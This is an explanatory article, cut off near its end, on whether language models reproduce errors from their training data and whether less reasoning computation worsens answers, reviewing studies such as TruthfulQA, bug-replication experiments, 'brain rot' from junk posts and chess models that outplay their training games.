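# Whether AI systems copy bad reasoning from their training data and give up quality for speed

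## The two claims and how language models learn

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next piece of a text and answers questions by generating text piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models learn from a vast amount of text, mostly written by people, and a good deal of it is wrong. Web pages repeat myths, worked solutions contain mistakes, and public code has bugs. The models also work quickly, and can write in a minute a program that might take a person a day. People who distrust AI on hard problems tend to base their distrust on one of these two facts.

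The copying claim is that a model's errors come from its training data, so a model will reason badly where people do. A stronger version is that no model can reason better than the text it learned from. The speed claim is that faster answers are worse.

A better chip makes a model faster without changing its answer. A model can also be faster because it generates less text before it commits to an answer, but then it does less computation on the problem, and the answer may well change. So the claim to test is whether less computation makes answers worse. Output that arrives faster than people can check it may also contain errors that slower work would have caught.

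Neither claim implies the other. A model could repeat mistakes from its training data even if it had a long time to work on a problem, and a model trained on flawless text could still make mistakes when it had to answer immediately.

People usually express the copying claim with a slogan from early computing, "garbage in, garbage out". Nobody knows who coined it. George Fuechsel, an instructor at IBM, believed he had, while teaching a course in 1958 or 1959, but he expressed doubt when he wrote about it in 2004. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces the phrase to an earlier article, in an Indiana newspaper of 10 November 1957, about an army programmer named William Mellin, who did not claim to have invented it. The idea is older than the phrase. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines in the nineteenth century, recalled people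 asking him whether his machine would give right answers if it were given wrong figures. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints the 1957 article, in which Mellin's "garbage" is sloppy programming. He explained that the machine could not correct the programmer's mistakes because it could not think for itself. The copying claim depends mostly on whether a language model can correct the mistakes in its input. By 1964 an Ohio newspaper had printed a longer version of the slogan that also mentioned speed, "Garbage In—Garbage Out—At Machine Speed".

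### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is the largest stage. The model works through its text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions:

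P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here P(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. Training adjusts the model so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the training texts:

loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Truth appears nowhere in the formula.

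Suppose that 70% of the texts that raise some question give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, and that nothing earlier in a text hints at which is coming. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of q, its average loss on that question is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61 (in natural logarithms). A model that put only 10% on the wrong answer would have a loss of about 1.64. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to repeat the mistake as often as people make it. Real text may contain hints, though. If the wrong answer is more common in forum posts and the right one in encyclopaedias, a model that can tell the two sources apart lowers its loss by learning both answers and where each tends to appear.

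Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

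Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. To improve a model's reasoning, developers use problems with worked solutions written by people or, very often, by a stronger model (distillation). The model still learns by predicting the next token, so it is still trained to imitate its examples. If a solution contains a bad step, making that step more likely lowers the model's loss. Most developers also train on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style.

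In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating example text. It makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Lambert reports that many developers therefore first sample several attempts at each problem, such as 16, and keep only the problems the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

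With this training, a model gets no reward when a copied mistake leads to a wrong final answer, even if the mistake was common enough for pretraining to reward it. This protection is only as reliable as whatever checks the answers, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, an answer key or a person. Checking only the final answer also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

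### How a model produces an answer

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Early users got one by adding "Let's think step-by-step" to a question, and models trained with reinforcement learning now write one by default. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a longer chain means more computation on the problem, and later steps can build on earlier ones. The speed claim is about thinking effort, which is how much of this reasoning a model may or must do before it answers. Lambert notes that some open models, including Qwen 3, let the user switch thinking on and off, while OpenAI's gpt-oss has low, medium and high settings.

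Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the made-up model above gives the popular wrong answer 70% of the time. At T = 0.5 it does so about 84% of the time, and at T = 0 it always does, because it picks the most likely token.

A model can do better than its average source. Suppose 40% of the training texts on a problem give the right answer and the other 60% are split among a dozen wrong ones. The right answer is still the most common, so the model gives it at temperature zero, where it always picks the likeliest text. This works because the errors are independent, meaning they differ from source to source. If most sources share the same error, the most common answer is wrong, and a model that picks the likeliest text does worse than its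 average source. Much of the disagreement over the copying claim is about which kind of error is more common on hard problems.

Because a model can try a problem many times, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

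With p = 0.1, ten attempts include at least one right answer 65% of the time, and fifty attempts do so 99.5% of the time. The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a test has two problems, and the model solves the first on 20% of attempts and never solves the second, the average p is also 0.1, but pass@10 averages only 45% because more attempts don't help with the second problem.

A high pass@k is useful only if a checker can pick out the right attempt. Without a checker, people usually take the answer that most attempts agree on, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Majority voting works when the wrong attempts give different answers, but if most attempts give the same wrong answer, adding more only confirms it, even though each attempt is drawn separately.

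### Four kinds of bad input

"Garbage" covers several things that enter training at different points. The most familiar kind is false statements, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, which appear mainly in pretraining data. Another kind is faulty reasoning steps, such as dividing both sides of an equation by something that might be zero. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so a filter that checks only answers will keep it.

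Wrong answer keys cause harm mainly in reinforcement learning, where the key is used to check the model's answers. If the key is wrong, training rewards any attempt that reaches the key's wrong answer and doesn't reward correct work. Bad working habits are harder to spot. Code that never handles an empty file, or that stores passwords unencrypted, contains no false statements, but a model trained on a lot of it may learn it as the normal way to write a program.

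### Errors that nobody wrote down

Not every mistake needs a mistake in the data behind it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, set out to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence, and they began by assuming training text with no errors in it at all. Their proof turns a language model into a judge. Take a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half random false ones, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor:

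error rate ≥ 2 × (the judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the text, which pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for each person. So wherever a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will also generate false ones, at about twice the rate.

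Kalai and colleagues use this to sort errors by cause. One cause is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Another cause is a model poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same system answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It presumably did not learn this from a web page. Models receive the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The error seems to support the speed claim rather than the copying claim, but R1 had also had more training than V3, so the comparison does not isolate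 the effect of thinking time.

The list also includes problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher, and questions unlike anything in the training text. The last item is "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that base models replicate factual errors from their data. Kalai and colleagues accept this, consider it too obvious to need a theorem, and add that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

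Later training has a separate problem because most tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise equal model that admits doubt. Their later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), describes a test of factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

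The proof is limited to base models, and it does not show what share of the errors in everyday use are copies. It does show that a model's error does not imply an error in its data, although people who make the copying claim often assume that it does.

### How to tell that an error was copied

A match between a model's error and a specific error in its training data is evidence of copying, and the more unusual the error, the stronger the evidence. If a model gives a chemical constant with the same two digits swapped as in a widely reposted table, copying is by far the best explanation. If it drops a minus sign, and some of its training solutions do too, the match proves little, because anyone doing algebra can make that mistake independently. Asking the model the same question repeatedly also gives a hint, because invented answers often vary, as the birthdays did, while a copied answer tends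 to recur. It is only a hint, because the miscounted Ds were fairly consistent too.

Matching also requires access to the data, which outsiders rarely have. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 and marks only ten as having open data. For two of those ten, most but not all of the data is open.

Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. Researchers train the same model with and without a particular error in the text, then check whether the model makes that error only when the text contained it. They have to look for that specific error because corrupted data can also make a model less accurate in general, which shows that the data did harm but not that the model copied anything. Repeating the pretraining of a large model for each comparison would be extremely expensive, so most experiments use small models or change only the fine-tuning data. It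 is therefore uncertain how far their results apply to the largest systems.

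## The case that models copy errors from their training data

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote in *TruthfulQA* that language models "are trained to predict human text and do not directly learn to be truthful". They expected models to repeat false claims that people often make.

Lin and colleagues called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes that answer likely. They distinguished these from mistakes caused by a lack of ability. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave 14,812 as the answer to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). The model had not learned to multiply, and it was not repeating something people believe. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so they should make fewer mistakes like this one and produce more imitative falsehoods.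 If so, making a model better at its training task makes it less truthful on questions that people commonly get wrong.

The argument applies to reasoning as well as facts. Proofs and diagnoses are text too, and if people often defend a conclusion with a bad step, a model that predicts their text well will write the bad step. Later training only partly corrects this, because many hard questions, such as those in medicine or public policy, have no automatic checker to catch a copied mistake.

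### Popular misconceptions

To test the prediction, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on 38 topics, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and tested them on the largest version of GPT-3. They dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437, and used what they learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model first. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as truthful.

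The best-performing model, GPT-3 with an instruction that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the person.

The larger models were generally less truthful than the smaller ones, as Lin and colleagues had predicted. The largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

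Odd wording could have produced the same trend, especially because Lin and colleagues had kept questions that GPT-3 answered wrongly. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and the larger models did better on those questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The GPT-Neo/J models also became less truthful with size, although nobody had used them to select the questions. These results fit copying better than confusion over wording. However, they do not show that any particular answer came from the training text, and Lin and colleagues conceded that the models might have some other weakness related to what the questions mean.

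TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Models released after the test came out scored better, though still far below the human participant, and later training is known to reduce common misconceptions. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have trained on them and score well by recalling them. A model that replied "No comment" every time would get full marks for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues also chose many of the questions because GPT-3 struggled with them, so the 58% does not estimate how often it told the truth in ordinary use.

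Most of the questions are about facts, but a few require an inference. When asked what cold weather outside tells us about global warming, GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax. If it copied that answer, it copied a bad argument along with a false conclusion. But the models answered in a sentence, with no chain of thought, so the test provides little evidence about whether they copy faulty steps when they work through a long problem.

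### A phrase from a scanning error

A popular myth appears on so many web pages that nobody can tell which of them a model learned it from. A mistake that two people would never make independently is easier to trace.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has appeared in several scientific papers in recent years. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a 2022 paper, since retracted, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov found a likely origin in two papers from the 1950s. Whoever digitised them had probably run the text of two columns together, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. He suspected that language models had trained on the scans and that researchers who used the models to help write their papers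 had then published the phrase.

A team at the Queensland University of Technology tested this by having various models continue passages from the 1950s papers. GPT-3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced the phrase, but models older than GPT-3 did not. OpenAI had named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as one of GPT-3's training sources, and the team concluded that the phrase had probably come from there.

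An error this peculiar is strong evidence of copying. But the team prompted the models with the original passages, so the test shows that the models had stored the phrase, but it doesn't show how often they would produce it unprompted. GPT-3 was also much larger than its predecessors, so the older models may have lacked both the training data containing the phrase and the capacity to memorise it. Repeating three words requires no reasoning, so the example isn't evidence of how models reason.

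Freethink also mentions Google's AI recommending glue on pizza, advice that the news site 404 Media traced to a joke on Reddit. This example is weaker because an AI search tool can read web pages while it answers, so the joke may not have been in its training data.

Later models may now learn from the papers that contain the phrase. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that he expects the problem to grow as datasets take in more text written by models. Shing-hon Lau, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, was more worried about code. If strange, faulty code entered the training data unnoticed, a model could repeat the vulnerability in every program it helped to write.

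Copied statements could also do harm in medicine. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues, along with TruthfulQA, as evidence that models replicate errors from their training data. This misinformation consists of false statements, so it is more relevant to what a model would tell a patient than to how it would reason through a difficult diagnosis.

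### Bugs in code

Lin and colleagues mentioned buggy code as a problem similar to imitated misconceptions. Code is better than trivia for studying copied reasoning, because each line of a program has to fit the logic of the lines before it. Public repositories also record both bugs and their later fixes, so researchers can check which a model writes.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that the bugs models write often overlap with common human programming errors, and attributes this to mistakes in the models' training code. The overlap alone is weak evidence of copying. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, looked for matches with specific bugs. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real defects in open-source Java projects, gave each model the code up to the line where the programmer had gone wrong, and compared the model's next line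 with the historical bug and with the fix. In one case, the code should have read a path from an object called p2, but the programmer had typed p1, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues had the models complete 546 ordinary lines of similar structure. The table gives the share of lines in each set that matched a historical version exactly. The last column covers only the buggy lines, meaning those identical to the old bug or closer to it than to the fix.

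| Model | Correct line, ordinary code | Correct line, bug-prone code | Old bug, bug-prone code | Share of buggy lines identical to the old bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.4% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 29.9% | 12.3% | 10.8% | 38.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 26.0% | 10.4% | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 15.6% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 23.5% |
| CodeGen-350M | 16.7% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 17.9% |
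| Gemma-7B | 18.5% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 15.0% |

Guo and colleagues report that on average 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. That figure does not match their results for the seven models, which average about 37%, or about 40% with all the buggy lines pooled. Exact copies were common by any of these figures. The models that reproduced the most fixes word for word also tended to reproduce the most bugs, as one would expect if they had memorised the projects' histories.

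In the most quoted comparison, GPT-4 got 29.85% of ordinary code exactly right but only 12.27% of bug-prone code. Copying explains some of the drop, because GPT-4 wrote the old bug on another 10.81% of the bug-prone lines. But a line that a programmer once got wrong is probably harder than average, and a model would do worse on harder lines even if it had never seen the bug. The scoring is also rough, because Guo and colleagues could not run single lines of code and instead judged each one by its resemblance to the historical buggy and fixed versions. Ten volunteers who sorted a sample of the results by hand agreed with the scoring 83.7% of the time.

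Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on bugs dating from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data. It still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, but the share of buggy lines that matched the historical bug word for word fell from 83% to 21%. The newer bugs came from different code, so the comparison is imperfect, but a fall that large suggests that GPT-4o had memorised many of the older ones. Memorisation seems to explain only part of the problem, because the ratio of buggy to correct lines didn't improve when the model copied less.

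Two possible remedies did not help. DeepSeek-R1, even with its chain of thought, reproduced the old bug exactly on 11.9% of the bug-prone lines and the fix on 13.9%. Choosing the line that most resembled the other models' answers gave no reliable improvement, as one would expect when models share their errors. However, the models could not run the program or test their answers, whereas coding assistants often can.

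All seven models are old by the standards of 2026. A more recent study, *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026), used small open models with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it remains uncertain how often the largest current systems copy bugs. The study added a check of the training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched Stack v2, the public collection from which the StarCoder2 models learned their code, for the buggy and fixed versions of 16,899 one-line Java bugs. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, both versions for 13% and only the bug for 7%.

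The models then completed each line five times. They wrote the bug more often than the fix in all four groups, and most often when the training data contained only the bug. Training data that contained only the fix helped very little. The same imbalance appears in the probabilities StarCoder2-7B gave the two versions. Measured by perplexity, a score based on the average loss per token, the fix was more likely in 57% of pairs when the training data contained neither version, 62% when it contained only the fix, and 44% when it contained only the bug.

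Differences between the groups of pairs may explain some of this apparent copying. Bugs that appeared in the training data without their fixes had survived an average of 14,152 changes to their project, against 4,735 when neither the bug nor its fix appeared. A bug that survives that long may look more like normal code, which would also lead a model to favour it.

The models were also more likely to write the bug than the correct version when a search found neither in their training data. This suggests that they were not copying the specific line, although the search could have missed near-copies and two of the models had other training sources. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs come naturally, since programmers wrote them and they got past testing and perhaps review. The lines before each bug were also written by the person who then made the mistake. A model may have learned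 the habit behind the mistake from thousands of similar programs, or it may make the mistake on its own for the same reasons the programmer did. This experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the first would still count as a form of copying.

### Junk posts and skipped steps

If models can pick up habits, training text might damage their reasoning even if it contains no faulty reasoning to copy. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, using posts from Twitter/X. They took four small, already trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on either junk posts or control posts. They then briefly fine-tuned all of them to follow instructions, using the same training for each.

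They defined junk in two ways. By the first definition, a junk post was short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such engagement. Each set came to about 1.2 million tokens. For the second definition, they had GPT-4o-mini sort posts by content and label superficial or sensational ones as junk. Its labels agreed with three graduate students' labels 76% of the time.

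Xing and colleagues then mixed junk and control posts in different proportions to see whether more junk did more harm. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The science scores are for school-level questions that the model answered with a chain of thought. The long-text scores are for finding and combining information in long passages.

| Share of junk | Science (short, popular junk) | Long text (short, popular junk) | Science (sensational junk) | Long text (sensational junk) |
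|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Before training on the tweets, the model scored 77.2 on the science questions and 93.9 on the long-text tests. Its scores fell steadily as the share of short, popular junk posts rose, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Sensational posts did clear harm only when the model trained on nothing else. Even with the short, popular posts, a mixture containing 20% junk gave almost the same scores as one with none. Developers pretrain on a far broader mixture than tweets, so the drop at 100% is a poor guide to what junk does in practice. The short, popular posts also differed from the controls in both length and popularity. When Xing and colleagues separated the two, popularity lowered the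 science score more (16.6 points, against 10.0 for length), while length lowered the long-text scores more.

GPT-4o-mini classified the model's mistakes on the science questions. After training on short, popular junk, the model had answered without any thinking in 84% of its failures. In other cases it made no plan, or began one and left out steps. The junk made an existing weakness worse, since skipping the thinking was also the main problem for the other versions of the model, including the original, and appeared in over 70% of their failures.

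This study is some of the best evidence in the group that training data can harm reasoning, because Xing and colleagues changed the data themselves and saw the reasoning change. The model seems to have learned to be brief from popular tweets, and then to have stayed brief on questions it needed to work through. This is an odd kind of copying, since a popular tweet is unlikely to contain a wrong answer to a school science question. The study therefore supports the speed claim as much as the copying claim.

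The damage was hard to undo. Xing and colleagues had the damaged model criticise its own answers and try again, which made it less accurate. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, the rate of skipped thinking returned almost to normal after six rounds, but GPT-4o-mini was also supplying some of the reasoning. Further fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, helped but did not fully repair the model. The junk had lowered its scores by 20 points on the science questions and about 23 points on the long-text tests. At best, the retrained model remained 17.3 and 9 points below the original. These were general-purpose examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether training aimed at reasoning, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checked answers, would have done better.

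### Failures that come from correct data

Cleaner data would not necessarily give cleaner reasoning, though people who make the copying claim usually assume it would. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can make errors even after training on flawless text, when the facts follow no pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) later found a case in which the facts were correct but the text contained a pattern the model should have ignored.

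The group, mostly from MIT and Northeastern University, fine-tuned the OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. They wrote all the facts of one type in a single sentence pattern, meaning a fixed order of parts of speech. For countries, one version put "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" between the place and the country. They kept the wording vague so that only the sentence pattern could reveal the type of fact.

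The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly when they appeared in their usual sentence pattern. Its accuracy fell to 40% when the same kind of fact appeared in a pattern from another subject, such as a place and its country in the sentence normally used for genres. The smaller models fell from 92% to 51% and from 93% to 42%. The largest model had learned the facts, but its ability to produce them depended on the sentence pattern, which was irrelevant to the facts themselves.

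Changing the meaning of a question but keeping its pattern had far less effect. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, the same rate as with synonyms. One model even answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but that result was not typical. In the main experiment, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% on sentences made of random words, so the models did need the sentence to make some sense.

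The design exaggerates the problem, since real text never ties each subject to one sentence pattern. Shaib and colleagues therefore ran similar tests on models they had not fine-tuned, using tasks from an existing training dataset, with mixed results. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at judging the mood of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when they put the task in an unfamiliar sentence pattern. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84% to 81% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

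This finding counts against the "garbage in, garbage out" version of the copying claim, because fact-checking the training data would not have removed the fault. Shaib and colleagues instead recommend varying the sentence structures within each subject. But the finding supports the broader suspicion that a model may respond to the form of a question and overlook its meaning, which is closer to bad reasoning than repeating a myth is. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told Zewe in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that the fault is "a byproduct of how we train models". The group had not yet studied it in reasoning models, which might notice that a question makes no sense while working through it.

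## The case that models can reason better than their training data

A chess experiment provides a counterexample to the strong version of the copying claim, that no model can reason better than the text it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of games between weak players. Some of the models played better than any of those players.

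### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. One used games by players rated up to 1000, another by players up to 1300 and the third by players up to 1500, which is about the average rating. Each model had 50 million parameters, very few by current standards, and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the group had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

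The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500 with the temperature close to zero. They beat the players in their training data only at low temperatures. The table shows how temperature affected the 1000 model's moves in games against Stockfish level 1, with Stockfish as the judge.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Model chose Stockfish's favourite move | Model chose one of Stockfish's top three |
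|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |

The chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average across all positions, but most of that gain came from a few positions where it rose much more. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and a low temperature removes many of these blunders.

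Zhang and colleagues also proved when this should happen. Suppose that k players are equally likely to have made any given move in the data. The model that fits the data best gives each move the average of the players' probabilities:

P(move) = [P₁(move) + P₂(move) + … + Pₖ(move)] / k

At temperature 1 the model chooses moves in exactly these proportions, so its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores. An average can't exceed its highest member, so a perfect imitator can't outscore the best player on average. The proof shows that the model outscores the best player on average at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, always choosing the most likely move would too.

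The blog post *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024) uses two players with opposite faults to illustrate how a model can outperform the players it learns from. Each player finds the correct move 40% of the time, but one otherwise moves too far left and the other too far right. Averaged across both players, the correct move has a probability of 40% and each mistake has 30%. A model that learns this average and always picks the most likely move is always correct, even though each player is wrong 60% of the time.

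Giving the most likely answer can also make a model less accurate than its training data, if most sources share a mistake. When 60% of sources answer a question correctly, a model that samples answers in proportion to its data is right 60% of the time, and one that gives the most likely answer is always right. If 60% of sources instead hold the same misconception and the rest are right, the sampling model is right 40% of the time and the other is always wrong.

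On a test where four questions out of five are of the first kind, with the most common answer right, and the fifth is of the second kind, with the most common answer wrong, a model that samples answers in proportion scores 56%. A model that always gives the likeliest answer scores 80%. The second model is far better than its average source, but all its mistakes are popular misconceptions. A model could therefore play chess better than its sources and still tell people that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

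The chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players' mistakes were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, which a majority vote removes. But 1500 players presumably miss much the same things as each other, and are not just 2000 players who slip at random.

To test this, the group measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. Moves varied least in the games of players rated up to 1500. But the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique, and it compares only three sets of games. All three models also finished near 1500, which may be the limit for a network that small playing without seeing the board. Zhang and Malach mention that Maia 1, a chess program of a different design that learned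 from players rated 1100 to 1200, also plays at about 1500, which counts against this explanation.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested averaging on written facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They replaced the names in a database of facts with invented ones so that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not already know the answers. They then simulated 100 authors who each had only 20% of the facts right and whose errors were random. After training on these authors' writing, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was right only about as often as a single author.

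Real errors are seldom this independent. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, but propose that a model can also do well by learning from text written mostly by people who know the subject. Suppose doctors are 5% of the population, and a medical myth is believed by 10% of doctors and 90% of everyone else. Then 86% of people believe it. But if doctors write 80% of the text about it, only 26% of the text repeats the myth, and the most likely answer is correct.

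In the group's experiments, a model could reach high accuracy even when each author knew only a small part of the facts, as long as there were enough authors and they wrote mainly about what they knew. The second condition is least likely to hold for popular myths, since the people who believe a myth may write about it more than anyone else.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of averaging as "just denoising of errors" and say they have no evidence that it leads to new abstract reasoning. A majority vote can only pick an answer that some source gave, so a model needs a method to solve a problem that appears in no source.

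### Learning a method instead of an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind a model's answers. The direct way to find out whether a document mattered would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the results, but each document would then need its own training run. They estimated the effect instead:

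influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. ∇L(x, θ) describes how the loss on the document changes with the parameters, H is the curvature of the loss over all the training data, and ∇f(θ) describes how the probability of the answer changes with the parameters. A large positive result means giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. To check the method, Ruis and colleagues removed its highest-ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

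They applied the method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million documents from the pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, with a chain of thought. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving a linear equation. For each question, the group then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

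| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in the collection, but the documents containing them had little influence. The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to explain the method. For the slope questions, documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

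A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers. This could have happened because the questions looked alike, so the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar to each other but needed no reasoning. Most of the correlation disappeared for those questions. Some of the correlation in the main experiment still seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

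The 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for sums with such small numbers. They also chose tasks that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, and did not trace the influence of fine-tuning data. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a learned method to new numbers in school mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how models reason in research or medical diagnosis.

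The copying claim could also be true in another form. If a model learns its methods from training text, it can learn a bad method the same way and apply it to problems that nobody has got wrong in print. The bug studies by Guo, Al-Kaswan and their colleagues are consistent with this, since the models often wrote bugs that were not exact copies.

### Choosing the text, and training on model output

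Developers can choose what text a model trains on. They can remove bad text, have a model rewrite it, or have a model write new text.

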